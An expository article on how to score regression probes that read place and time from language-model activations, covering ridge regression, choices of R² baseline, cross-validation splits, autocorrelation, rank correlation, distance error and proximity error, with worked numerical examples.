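# Evaluating regression probes for place and time: metrics, data splits and autocorrelation

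## What a regression probe measures

A regression probe is a simple statistical model, usually a linear one, that predicts a continuous quantity from the internal activity of a neural network, in this case a language model. When a language model processes a name such as "Caspian Sea", each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. To test whether the activations carry information about where the Caspian Sea lies, a researcher can fit a probe to predict latitude and longitude from them, then check it on names not used in the fitting. If the predictions are close, the activations contain the location in a form that a simple model can extract.

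Researchers tried this on places before language models became large. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, fitted linear probes to the names of 3,527 cities. With models such as BERT and GPT-2, the predictions missed by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, which is about accurate enough to identify the continent. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used the much larger Llama-2 models and tens of thousands of names, and the predicted locations formed a recognisable map of the world. Llama-2 is now an old model family, but the datasets and code are public, and re-analyses from 2026 still start from the 2023 scores.

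### From a name to a prediction

The researcher starts with a list of entities, such as places, people or songs, that each have a name and a known position in space or time. In the basic version, the researcher runs each name through the language model by itself, preceded only by a beginning-of-text marker, and saves the activations from one layer at the name's last token. Most names span several tokens. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, counted a median of three with the tokenizer of Pythia, another family of open models. These models compute each position from the tokens up to and including it, so only the last position can draw on the whole name. The saved activations amount to 4,096 numbers per entity for Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

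Some studies put words around the name. For example, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, put each place name in a question about where in the world the place is. Such a question seems to matter little. Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking the model for the coordinates or the release date made almost no difference to the probe's performance, although putting ten random tokens before the name made it clearly worse.

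Suppose there are *n* entities and each has *d* activations. Stack them into a table *A* with *n* rows and *d* columns. Put the true values into a second table *Y*, with one column for a date or two columns for latitude and longitude. The probe is a table of weights *W*, with *d* rows and as many columns as *Y*, and its predictions are the product *AW*. Ridge regression chooses the weights by

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2$$

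The first term is the sum of squared prediction errors. The second is the ridge penalty, the sum of the squared weights times a positive number λ, which sets the penalty's strength. Setting the derivative with respect to *W* to zero gives $(A^TA + \lambda I)W = A^TY$, and therefore

$$\hat{W} = (A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY$$

where $A^T$ is *A* with rows and columns exchanged and *I* is the *d*-by-*d* identity matrix. With any λ above zero the inverse exists, even when some columns of *A* nearly duplicate others.

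The probe needs a penalty because it has so many weights. Godey and colleagues, following the 2023 split, keep 20% of world places for testing, which leaves roughly 31,700 for fitting. With 8,192 weights per coordinate, that is fewer than four places per weight, so plain least squares would partly fit chance features of the sampled places. Ridge regression reduces this by shrinking the fit more in some directions than in others. If *s*² is the sum of squared activations along some direction, the penalty multiplies the least-squares fit along that direction by *s*²/(*s*² + λ). The fit barely changes along directions in which the activations vary a lot, and shrinks towards zero along those in which they vary little.

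As written, the formula has no constant term, so a probe whose weights had all shrunk to zero would put every place at 0° latitude and 0° longitude, in the Atlantic off West Africa. Subtracting the training means first, or fitting an intercept as Barenholtz does, makes such a probe predict the average training location instead.

The last step is to multiply the activations of entities not used in fitting by the fitted weights and compare the results with the true values. The usual summary is R², which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of predicting a mean. It is one for perfect predictions, zero for a probe that does only as well as the mean, and negative for a probe that does worse.

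### Training sets, folds and autocorrelation

The training set contains the entities used to fit the probe's weights, and the test set contains those held back for scoring. If the data is split only once, the score depends somewhat on which entities end up in each set. Cross-validation reduces that dependence. It divides the data into several parts, called folds, fits the probe on all but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats until each fold has been left out once.

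Cross-validation is also used to choose λ. Gurnee and Tegmark use leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single entity; for ridge regression, a shortcut gives the result without refitting the probe thousands of times. They run it inside the training set, so the test entities don't affect λ. The layer should also be chosen without the test set, since trying every layer on it and reporting the best one would overstate the probe's performance. The 2023 table avoids this by reporting every model at 60% of its depth, while Barenholtz picks the layer on a validation portion of the training data.

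Autocorrelation is the tendency of things close together in space or time to have similar values. Neighbouring towns necessarily have nearly the same latitude, but their activations tend to be similar too. Barenholtz plausibly suggests that this is because texts about places in one region share words for its language, culture and weather, and texts about contemporaries share the vocabulary of their era. Liétard and colleagues measured the effect with cosine similarity, which equals one when two vectors (lists of numbers) point in the same direction. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the average similarity between two cities was 0.51 if they were in the same country and 0.24 if they were not. In BERT the gap was much smaller, 0.83 against 0.77. A test city may therefore be close to a training city in both location and activations.

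### The 2023 datasets and scores

Gurnee and Tegmark built three datasets of places and three of dates. The world places come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and include towns, lakes and buildings whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The United States set adds counties, postcodes and colleges. The New York City set is a municipal list of places such as schools, churches, bridges and housing, most of them obscure. In the date datasets, the historical figures are the 350 most famous people to die in each decade from 1000 BC to AD 2000, ranked by their position in the Wikidata database, which is an imperfect measure of fame. The artworks are songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines are from the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020.

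| Dataset | Entities | Target | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Artworks | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
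| Headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The numbers are undisputed, but people disagree about what they mean. Barenholtz re-ran the procedure with Llama-2-7B and got 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for historical figures. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, matched all 186,669 released rows to the strings that the model received and got 0.218 for New York City, against the published 0.219. Garg's interpretation starts from the premise that a probe's R² has no fixed meaning.

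The way the datasets were built can affect what a probe measures. About a quarter of the world place names originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of the state, but the model can still use the state name because it remains in the string. Artworks are listed with their creator's name ("Stephen King's It") because many titles are too generic to identify a work on their own. For this dataset they used a grouped split, which puts everything by one creator in either the training set or the test set. They also grouped New York locations that belong to one complex, such as a university or an airport. They describe no grouping for the other four datasets. Barenholtz treats the released split for world places and historical figures as random, with each entity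 assigned by chance.

The scores rise with model size on every dataset, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 falls between the two models in the table each time. Godey and colleagues extended the world-places result to many smaller models and found the same trend, with some geographic signal even in tiny ones. A larger model also gives the probe more columns, which could raise the score on its own. To check this, Godey and colleagues joined each list of activations to a copy of itself and saw the scores drop slightly. This is a weak control because a copied column gives a linear probe no new direction to use. Barenholtz ran a better check by compressing the activations of Llama-2-7B to 300 numbers per place. R² fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and from 0.88 to 0.87 for longitude.

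Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. Its R² was never more than about 0.02 higher than the linear probe's, and on headlines with the 7B model it was almost 0.1 lower. They took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them.

### What a score can and cannot answer

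A score of 0.911 for world places invites at least three conclusions, and they need separate evidence.

The most modest claim is that a probe can predict the target for new entities from regions its training data covers. A probe fitted on thousands of places, a few hundred of them French, will locate a French town that was not in its training data. A random split tests this ability, and probes clearly have it for world places.

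A stronger claim is that the probe also works for unfamiliar places, so that one fitted without any French places would still put French towns roughly where they belong. Gurnee and Tegmark explain why success in familiar places does not guarantee this. A model's activations might record which country a place is in and nothing else about its position. Ridge regression could then give each country's signal a weight equal to that country's latitude, and the probe would place every town at the centre of its country. The probe would score well, but the arrangement of the countries would come entirely from the coordinates in the training set. To test for this, they held out whole countries, and the probes did worse on those, though better than chance.

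Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction outside probing. They trained recent open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from rental listings, then tested them at the training locations and in regions left out of the training data. Giving the location as written coordinates worked best for recalling descriptions from training, while a continuous numerical encoding of position did better in the left-out regions. The parallel with probing is loose, because recall at the training locations is easier than anything a probe's test set requires, but the results show that the choice of test locations can change which method looks better.

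No probe score can establish that the model uses the information, for instance when it answers a question about where a city is. That is a stronger claim than the score can support under any metric or data split, because the score measures what an outside observer can extract, and the probe plays no part in the model's computation. Gurnee and Tegmark make this point when they introduce their method, citing *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020).

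In that paper, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For a matching network whose training data mixed the tenses, the figure was 82.9%. Much of the signal seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with, since accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63% in a companion experiment with random starting vectors. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from the activations and measured the effect on behaviour. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises their result as showing no relation between how well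 a probe did and how much the property mattered for the task.

Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the activations and observing the output. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, did this with two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When they changed a city's activations so that a probe's estimate moved closer to the true location, the models got better at predicting words such as the city's country. Moving the estimate further away made these predictions worse. For dates, Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, took 1,400 artworks from the 2023 dataset and shifted Llama-2-7B's activations at the end of each title towards a chosen year. The release years the model then produced moved towards that year, so at least some of the information that probes find affects what the model writes.

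In Modell's results, the shifts worked best at layers 8 and 14, weakened sharply after layer 15 and had no effect from layer 20 on. But the release date can be read about as well from those later layers as from the middle ones. A probe at layer 24 would therefore score well on activations that, at that position, no longer influence the answer. The shifts probably come too late there because information from the title has already reached the later words of the prompt.

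A probe can therefore support only the two more modest conclusions, and its score for them depends on the metric and the data split, both chosen after the activations are saved. If a probe gets the layout of French towns right but places them all ten degrees too far east, the shift lowers R² but doesn't change a rank correlation computed over those towns. The split determines whether the probe's training data includes any French towns.

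## R² and what it is compared with

For test entities with true values $y_i$ and probe predictions $\hat{y}_i$, the formula for R² is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - m)^2}$$

where *m* is the mean. Squared error alone is hard to interpret because, as Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R^2*, point out, it depends on the unit of measurement and on how much the values vary. The ratio has no unit. An R² of 0.75 means that the probe's squared error is a quarter of the mean's, whether the target is in degrees or years.

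Because R² uses squared errors, a high score makes predictions look more precise than they are. The root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. Llama-2-70B's R² of 0.911 on world places therefore corresponds to errors about 30% as large as those from always guessing the mean, and its R² of 0.359 on New York City places corresponds to errors about 80% as large.

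### Which mean?

The formula does not specify which entities *m* averages over. The usual software uses the test entities. The *r2_score* function in scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, receives only the true and predicted test values, so it cannot use any other mean.

Hawinkel and colleagues use the mean of the training data instead. Their R² compares the model with a predictor that has learned only the average, both fitted on the training data. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) adopted this version in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, where they predicted brain recordings from GPT-2-XL activations. A positive score then means that predictions from the activations were more accurate than the training average. A score computed against the test mean can't be read in quite the same way, because nobody could have predicted that mean without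 knowing the test answers.

For *n* test entities, the two denominators are related by

$$\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2 = \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{test}})^2 + n\,(\bar{y}_{\text{test}} - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2$$

The last term is never negative, so R² against the training mean is never lower than R² against the test mean. Under a random split with 20% of the 39,585 world places in the test set, the denominators typically differ by about one part in 6,000, which is too little to show in the published scores. But if the test set is a whole country, the two means can be far apart.

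Hawinkel and colleagues also derive the expected squared error of the training mean as a prediction for a new value. The new value has variance σ² around the population mean, and the training mean, computed from *n* values, has variance σ²/*n* around it. The two deviations are independent, so the expected squared error is the sum of these variances, σ²(*n* + 1)/*n*. The correction adds 5% to the denominator with 20 training values and almost nothing with 30,000. But the derivation assumes that training and test values come from the same distribution, which is false for a held-out country. In that case, the researcher has to sum the test values' squared distances from the training mean directly.

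### Why a test score can be negative

A linear probe with an intercept can't have a negative R² on its own training data, because setting its weights to zero and predicting the mean would already give an R² of zero. On new data, R² can be negative. In one of scikit-learn's examples, the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 3, 2 and 1. The squared errors add up to 8, compared with 2 for predicting the mean, so R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

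It helps to split the score into parts. Let *r* be the correlation between predictions and true values, *k* the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true values (σ), and *b* the average error. Expanding the squares gives, for R² against the test mean,

$$R^2 = r^2 - (r-k)^2 - \left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

The second term penalizes predictions with the wrong spread, and the third penalizes predictions that are too high or too low on average. Ordinary least squares makes both penalties zero on the training data, so textbooks can treat R² as the squared correlation. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) shows that this identity fails out of sample and derives separate formulas for the two quantities. In the reversed list, *r* is −1 and *k* is 1, so R² is 1 − 4 = −3.

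The spread penalty is zero when *k* equals *r*, rather than when *k* equals one. A probe whose predictions correlate at 0.6 with the true values gets its best R² when its predictions are spread 60% as widely as those values, which pulls distant places towards the middle of the map. Hydrologists know this behaviour well because they score river-flow models with the same formula, which they call Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency. Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Note*, cite a 2009 analysis by Gupta and colleagues which found that this measure gives higher scores to models with conservative estimates of extremes.

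A score can also fall below zero because the probe has too many weights for its training set. Tipton calculates how much accuracy this costs under leave-one-out cross-validation. Let ρ² be the share of variance that the best possible linear predictor would explain. If all observations have about equal influence on the fit, ordinary least squares with *p* predictors and *n* observations loses roughly

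$$(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{p+1}{n-p-1}$$

from that share, and it breaks even with the mean when ρ² is about (*p* + 1)/*n*. Llama-2-70B supplies 8,192 activations per name. If four fifths of the 19,838 New York places go into training, the break-even point is about 0.52. A probe without a ridge penalty would then be expected to score below zero even if the activations could linearly explain half the variance. Uneven influence raises the bar further. So a poor R² may mean that the training set was too small, not that the information was missing, and scores from training sets of very different sizes aren't directly comparable.

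### The same error in one country and worldwide

Suppose that a country's places have a latitude standard deviation of 3°, and the probe puts each of them exactly 6° too far north. The squared error is 36 and the variance is 9, so within the country

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{36}{9} = -3$$

Now suppose that every place on Earth had the same error, and that the worldwide standard deviation is 25°. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{36}{625} = 0.94$$

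In both calculations, the probe makes the same errors and puts the places in perfect north-south order, so the scores differ only because the denominator changed. The within-country score equals that of the reversed list above, so an R² of −3 can occur with either perfect or perfectly reversed order.

The choice of mean matters just as much here. Suppose that the researcher left this country out of training and that its average latitude is 20° away from the training mean. The training mean's average squared error on the country is 9 + 400 = 409, and R² against it is 1 − 36/409 = 0.91. The same predictions score −3 against the country's own mean, a baseline that requires already knowing the country's average latitude. The training mean requires no knowledge of the country, so 0.91 is the relevant score for a claim that the probe can find an unfamiliar country. Neither score is much use for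 a claim that the probe can tell the country's north from its south, because the constant shift dominates the −3 and the distance from the training mean dominates the 0.91.

For errors of a given size, R² rises with the range of the sample. Hawinkel and colleagues see an advantage in R² having no units, because this allows comparisons between different outcome variables. Such comparisons are fair for judging how much each predictor improves on the mean, but not for judging how precise its predictions are. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) calls even the comparison between streamflow and temperature problematic, because the two come from processes with different properties.

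Comparing R² between datasets can be misleading. Probes on Llama-2-7B score 0.881 on the world dataset and 0.219 on the New York City dataset. These scores are averages over latitude and longitude, but if we assume for simplicity that they hold for latitude alone, we can convert them to errors in degrees. With a worldwide standard deviation of 25°, a score of 0.881 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 8.6°. All of New York City lies within about 0.42° of latitude, so the standard deviation of its places can't exceed half of that, and a score of 0.219 corresponds to an error of at most 0.19°. The New York City probe's error is therefore more than forty times smaller, despite its much lower R². On the world dataset, an error of 0.19° would give an R² above 0.9999.

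Gurnee and Tegmark expected the low New York scores because most of the places are obscure. This is probably part of the reason, but the city's small size would lower R² even for famous places, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two causes.

Predictions of dates can also have a high R² despite large errors when the dates span a long period. Llama-2-7B's R² for the year of death of historical figures is 0.78, but the death years span nearly 2,800 years, and Barenholtz found a median error of 95 years.

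Barenholtz also gives a case in which range accounts for much of the difference between two scores. Llama-2-7B scored 0.82 on historical figures with an entry in Wikipedia2Vec, a collection of fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, and 0.68 on those without one. The standard deviation of death years was 482 years in the first group and 396 in the second. The scores therefore correspond to root-mean-square errors of about 204 and 224 years. If the second group had been as spread out as the first, with the same errors, it would have scored about 0.78. On this rough calculation, about 0.10 of the 0.14 gap comes from the narrower range and only 0.04 from larger errors.

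### One score from several folds

Cross-validation produces a set of test predictions for each fold. Researchers can get a single R² from these sets either by pooling the predictions and summing all the squared errors before taking one ratio, or by computing R² for each fold and averaging the results.

Hawinkel and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data with a known true R². For a model with one predictor, they generated 1,000 datasets for each setting, with between 20 and 100 observations, and used ten folds. Pooling was unbiased and varied little. Averaging fold scores with the training data in the denominator also varied little, but was too low when the signal was weak. Averaging fold scores with each fold's own test variance in the denominator was very unstable and far too low in small samples, and some of the bias remained at 100 observations. With 20 observations, for example,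 each fold contains only two, and if those two are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the fold's score is hugely negative. Feghhi and colleagues followed Hawinkel and colleagues' recommendation to pool predictions.

With thousands of entities in each random fold, pooling and averaging give nearly the same R², but they can differ widely when the folds are countries or centuries. Suppose two countries of equal size are centred 30° north and 30° south of the overall mean, latitude has a standard deviation of 3° within each, and the probe puts every place 6° too far north. R² is then −3 in each country, and so is the average. The pooled variance is 9 + 900 = 909, which gives a pooled R² of 0.96.

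Klotz and colleagues call this the "Divide and Measure Nonconformity". In their opening example, a river model scores 0.77 in an ordinary period, 0.75 during a flood and 0.80 over both together. This happens because each part's denominator uses that part's own mean, which fits the part at least as well as the overall mean does. The parts' denominators therefore add up to no more than the overall denominator, while their squared errors add up to exactly the overall numerator. As a result, the overall score can be higher than every part's score, but it can't be lower than all of them.

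Averaging R² across blocks also weights each block's mean squared error by the inverse of the block's variance, so a small country whose places all lie near one latitude can dominate the result. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* describes the same sensitivity when hydrologists average scores across many rivers. If all the true values in a block are equal, R² has no finite value, and scikit-learn by default returns 0 for any imperfect prediction. A block of people who all died in the same year would then enter the average as a zero, however far off the predictions were.

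Some researchers replace negative R² scores with zero before averaging. Feghhi and colleagues did this across recording sites in the brain, so that noisy sites would not dominate the average. Doing this for held-out countries would be a bad idea, because it would turn an R² of −3 into 0 and hide the failures that the holdout was meant to reveal.

Klotz and colleagues suggest a better fix, which is to compute the variance in the denominator from one reference set, normally the training data, and use it for every part. The score is then a rescaled mean squared error, so the overall score always lies between the lowest and highest scores of the parts. Reporting the error itself has the same effect. Barenholtz considers R² within a single held-out group uninformative because the group's variance is so small, and therefore reports a median error for each group and one pooled R² for all of them.

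When R² is pooled over blocks, an uninformed predictor no longer scores zero. The pooled denominator uses the mean of all entities, including those in the block being tested, while a predictor that knows only the training mean has a worse guess, because leaving a block out shifts the training mean away from it. With *K* blocks of equal size, each block's mean lies *K*/(*K* − 1) times as far from its training mean as from the overall mean. For five blocks this multiplies the squared distance by 1.56, so if nearly all the variance lies between blocks, always guessing the training mean scores about −0.56. A probe with a pooled R² of −0.2 could therefore be much better than that baseline. This affects how to interpret the negative scores that Barenholtz found on held-out continents.

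### Outliers, skewed dates and two coordinates

Squaring weights large errors heavily. One error of 1,000 years adds as much to the numerator as a hundred errors of 100 years. Longitude can produce large errors artificially. If a probe predicts 179° east for a place at 179° west, the formula counts an error of 358°, although the two points are 2° apart.

Llama-2-7B's errors on historical figures seem to have a long tail. For those with a Wikipedia2Vec entry, the median error was 84 years, while the root-mean-square error works out at about 204. If the errors were normally distributed around zero with that root-mean-square error, the median would be about 138 years. Most predictions are therefore better than you would expect from R², and a minority are much worse.

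The death years are also unevenly spread. Barenholtz divided the historical figures by death year into five groups of nearly equal size. The earliest group covers more than 2,000 years, from 935 BC to 1150, and each of the others covers 200 to 235 years. If the mean death year is around 1400, a death in 500 BC adds 1,900², or 3.6 million, to the denominator of R², while a death in 1900 adds 250,000. A probe can therefore get a large part of its score by distinguishing ancient figures from modern ones. Barenholtz calculated that a predictor using only whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or later would reach an R² of 0.80, slightly above Llama-2-7B's 0.78.

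One way to reduce the influence of extreme values is to replace squared errors with absolute ones. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* guide describes such a score, called D²:

$$D^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i |y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{\sum_i |y_i - \text{median}(y)|}$$

D² uses the median instead of the mean because the median is the constant guess with the smallest total absolute error. It still compares predictions with a constant, so it still depends on the range of the sample. It also tends to be lower than R² for the same predictions. In the guide's example, four predictions with an R² of 0.948 have a D² of 0.764. Most of that drop comes from not squaring the errors, since 1 − √(1 − 0.948) is about 0.77. D² is therefore better compared with 1 − √(1 − R²), and a large gap between the two would suggest outliers or skew.

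A probe for latitude and longitude has two R² scores, one for each coordinate. The evaluation code that Gurnee and Tegmark released averages them equally, which is also scikit-learn's default. The alternative is to weight each score by its coordinate's variance, which is equivalent to adding up the squared errors for both coordinates and dividing by their combined squared deviations from the mean. Longitude varies much more than latitude on a world map. If the standard deviations were 75° for longitude and 25° for latitude, longitude would get nine times the weight. A probe scoring 0.5 on latitude and 0.9 on longitude would then have a plain average of 0.70 and a weighted average of 0.86.

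The plain average of the latitude and longitude scores is better for most purposes, because weighting by variance would make the combined score depend almost entirely on longitude. Weighting by variance in degrees also has no clear physical meaning, since a degree of longitude covers half as much ground at 60° north as at the equator. For Llama-2-7B on a random split, the choice makes no difference because R² is 0.88 for both coordinates. When the two scores differ, it is simplest to report both.

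### When to use R²

R² works best for comparing layers, models or other representations on the same test entities. The denominator is then the same for all of them, so ranking by R² is the same as ranking by squared error, and the range of the sample doesn't give any of them an advantage. Llama-2-7B's R² for latitude was 0.89 on places with a Wikipedia2Vec entry but 0.70 on places without one, so Barenholtz compared the model with the Wikipedia2Vec vectors only on places that have an entry.

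It is also a reasonable choice when the claim concerns actual coordinates or dates, but not when it concerns only their order or layout.

Even a comparison on the same entities needs an uncertainty estimate. Hawinkel and colleagues derive a standard error for R² that assumes independent observations, but places in the same country are not independent. Barenholtz resampled whole countries instead. On nearly 6,000 test places, the difference in R² between Pythia-2.8B and the Wikipedia2Vec vectors was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.05. A lead of 0.02 or 0.03 between such different representations could easily depend on which countries are in the test set.

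Papers should report R² with the standard deviation σ of the test values, so that readers can convert it into a root-mean-square error of σ√(1 − R²). They should also report the type of split and the median error in the original unit, which is less sensitive to outliers. For a blocked split, readers also need to know which mean is in the denominator of R² and whether the score was computed on pooled predictions or averaged over blocks. For Llama-2-7B on the historical figures with a Wikipedia2Vec entry, a usable report would give an R² of 0.82 on a random split, a standard deviation of 482 years and a median error of 84 years.

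## Rank correlation, distance error and proximity error

Rank correlation measures whether the probe has the places in the right order, and distance error measures how many kilometres a typical prediction misses by. A reader can't work out either from an R² of 0.79 alone. Gurnee and Tegmark also report proximity error, the share of all predictions that are closer to an entity's true position than its own prediction is.

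### Rank correlation

Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the values. Rank the *n* test entities by true value, then rank them again by predicted value. The coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. If no values are tied, it simplifies to

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i g_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $g_i$ is the difference between entity *i*'s two ranks. It is 1 for perfect order, −1 for reversed order and about 0 for random order. Tied values share the average of the ranks they would have occupied, and the short formula is then no longer exact. Death years are full of ties, so for dates it is safer to correlate the ranks directly.

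Rank correlation stays the same if every prediction shifts by a constant or the whole map shrinks to half its size, so it suits a claim about layout but not one about actual coordinates. For places, Gurnee and Tegmark compute it separately for latitude and longitude and average the two.

In a large sample, rank correlation also barely reflects local order. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect list lowers the coefficient by $12/(n(n^2-1))$, which is 0.1 for five entities and about 0.00000000003 for 7,500. A more realistic case is a probe that sorts people correctly into *K* equally large periods but orders them at random within each period. Its expected coefficient is roughly $1 - 1/K^2$, or 0.96 for five periods and 0.99 for ten. So a rank correlation of 0.96, which looks nearly perfect, can come from a probe that only identifies which fifth of the timeline each person belongs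 to.

### Distance error

For dates, the distance error $d_i$ is the number of years between the prediction and the true value. For places it is the great-circle distance, the length of the shortest route over the Earth's surface. With latitudes $\varphi_1, \varphi_2$ and longitudes $\theta_1, \theta_2$, the haversine formula gives

$$d = 2R\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\varphi_2-\varphi_1}{2}\right)+\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\theta_2-\theta_1}{2}\right)}$$

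where *R* is the Earth's radius. *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle coordinates, uses a radius of 6,371 km and puts the formula's inaccuracy at under 0.5% for most distances. That is negligible for probes that miss by hundreds of kilometres.

Unlike R², an error in kilometres means the same thing whether the test set covers one city or the whole world, but judging it requires a baseline. Two random points on a sphere the size of Earth are on average a quarter of the circumference apart, or about 10,008 km. In *The Sonar Moment* (2026), a benchmark in which audio models guess where a recording was made, random guesses had a median error of 10,062 km. Random guessing is too weak a baseline for a probe, because a probe that has learned only the average training location will usually beat it.

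Liétard and colleagues used a stricter reference. They shuffled the coordinates among the places, trained the same kind of probe on the shuffled data, repeated this ten times, and reported

$$1 - \frac{\text{mean distance error of the probe}}{\text{mean distance error of the shuffled controls}}$$

Linear probes on city names scored 0.36 with GPT-2, 0.50 with Word2Vec and 0.56 with the large version of BERT. The ratio has the same structure as R², but with kilometres instead of squared degrees, so it also depends on how widely the test places are spread. For this reason, it's best to report the distance alongside it.

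The mean distance error is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i$, and the median is the distance that half of the errors fall below. A minority of guesses on the wrong continent can raise the mean far above the median. In *The Sonar Moment*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a median error of 480 km, and three quarters of its errors were below 1,889 km, but its mean error was above 3,100 km on each of the four kinds of sound that the benchmark lists separately (animals, music, nature and things). Refusals probably add to the mean, since each one counts as 10,000 km.

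The median has the opposite problem, because the errors above it could all double without changing it. Also reporting the quartiles, or the distance that 90% of errors fall below, is an easy fix.

Another option is to turn each distance into a bounded score before averaging. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), which tests vision-language models on a game of locating photographs, uses a score that starts at 5,000 and halves with every 1,034 km of error, then converts the average score back into a distance. For two guesses that miss by 100 km and 10,000 km, the mean error is 5,050 km, while the converted figure is about 1,130 km. The halving distance comes from the game, and a different one would change the result. For probes, a median with quartiles is easier to interpret.

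### Proximity error

Gurnee and Tegmark add proximity error because the same distance can be a serious mistake in one region and a minor one in another. Their example is an error of 500 km, which matters far more for a city on the East Coast of the United States than for one in Siberia. The East Coast city has many other cities within that distance, while the Siberian one may have hardly any.

For entity *i*, with true position $y_i$ and prediction $\hat{y}_i$, the proximity error is

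$$P_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,d(\hat{y}_j, y_i) < d(\hat{y}_i, y_i)\,\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if entity *j*'s prediction is closer to $y_i$ than entity *i*'s own prediction is, and 0 otherwise. A proximity error of 0 means that no other prediction is closer. If predictions were assigned to entities at random, an entity's own prediction would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the order from nearest to farthest, so on average about half of the others would be closer, which gives a chance level of 0.5.

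For ordinary test places, Gurnee and Tegmark report a proximity error of 0.071 with Llama-2-7B, averaged over countries. In a pool of 7,900 test places, that means about 560 predictions are closer to a typical place than its own prediction is. For historical figures, the average is 0.129. By comparison, if the true values are evenly spaced, the probe that sorts people into equal periods and shuffles the predictions within each one has an expected proximity error of about 0.127 with five periods and 0.065 with ten. The comparison is loose, because the published figure is an average over centuries with very different numbers of people. Still, it suggests that a probe can score near 0.13 without finely ordering the timeline.

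Proximity error can be misleadingly low when predictions are tied. A probe that gives the same answer for every entity has a proximity error of 0, because no prediction is strictly closer than any other. Counting each tie as half a closer prediction gives this useless probe a more appropriate error of about 0.5. Ordinary ridge probes rarely produce exact ties, but the reference predictors that researchers compare them with often do, such as one that predicts the average location of each country.

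Proximity error also depends on which entities are in the dataset. Gurnee and Tegmark note that their world places, drawn from English Wikipedia, are skewed towards English-speaking countries and include more railway stations in the United Kingdom than anywhere else. If a prediction is off by 50 km in England, many more of the other places' predictions will therefore lie closer to the true location than they would for the same error in an equally populated part of China, so a good score requires more local precision where Wikipedia covers more places.

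Finally, a researcher has to choose the pool of predictions to compare with. Gurnee and Tegmark's definition refers only to "predictions" and doesn't specify whether these include the training entities. For a large random sample of places this should make little difference, since the metric is a share, though predictions for training entities will be somewhat too accurate. Restricting the pool to one region makes a large difference. If a country has 1% of the world's places, and a probe puts all of them inside the country but in random positions, their proximity error is about 0.01 against a worldwide pool and 0.5 against the country's own places. A paper that reports proximity error for a held-out country therefore needs to state which pool it used.

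### Five points on a line

In a small example, five entities have true positions 0, 10, 20, 30 and 100, and a probe predicts 4, 9, 12, 33 and 60. The table gives the probe's scores, followed by those of three altered versions.

| Predictions | R² | Rank correlation | Mean proximity error | Mean absolute error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 12, 33, 60 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 | 11.2 | 4 |
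| 9, 4, 12, 33, 60 (first two swapped) | 0.71 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 13.2 | 8 |
| 4, 9, 12, 33, 100 (last one corrected) | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 15, 25, 35, 45, 115 (all 15 too high) | 0.82 | 1 | 0.20 | 15 | 15 |

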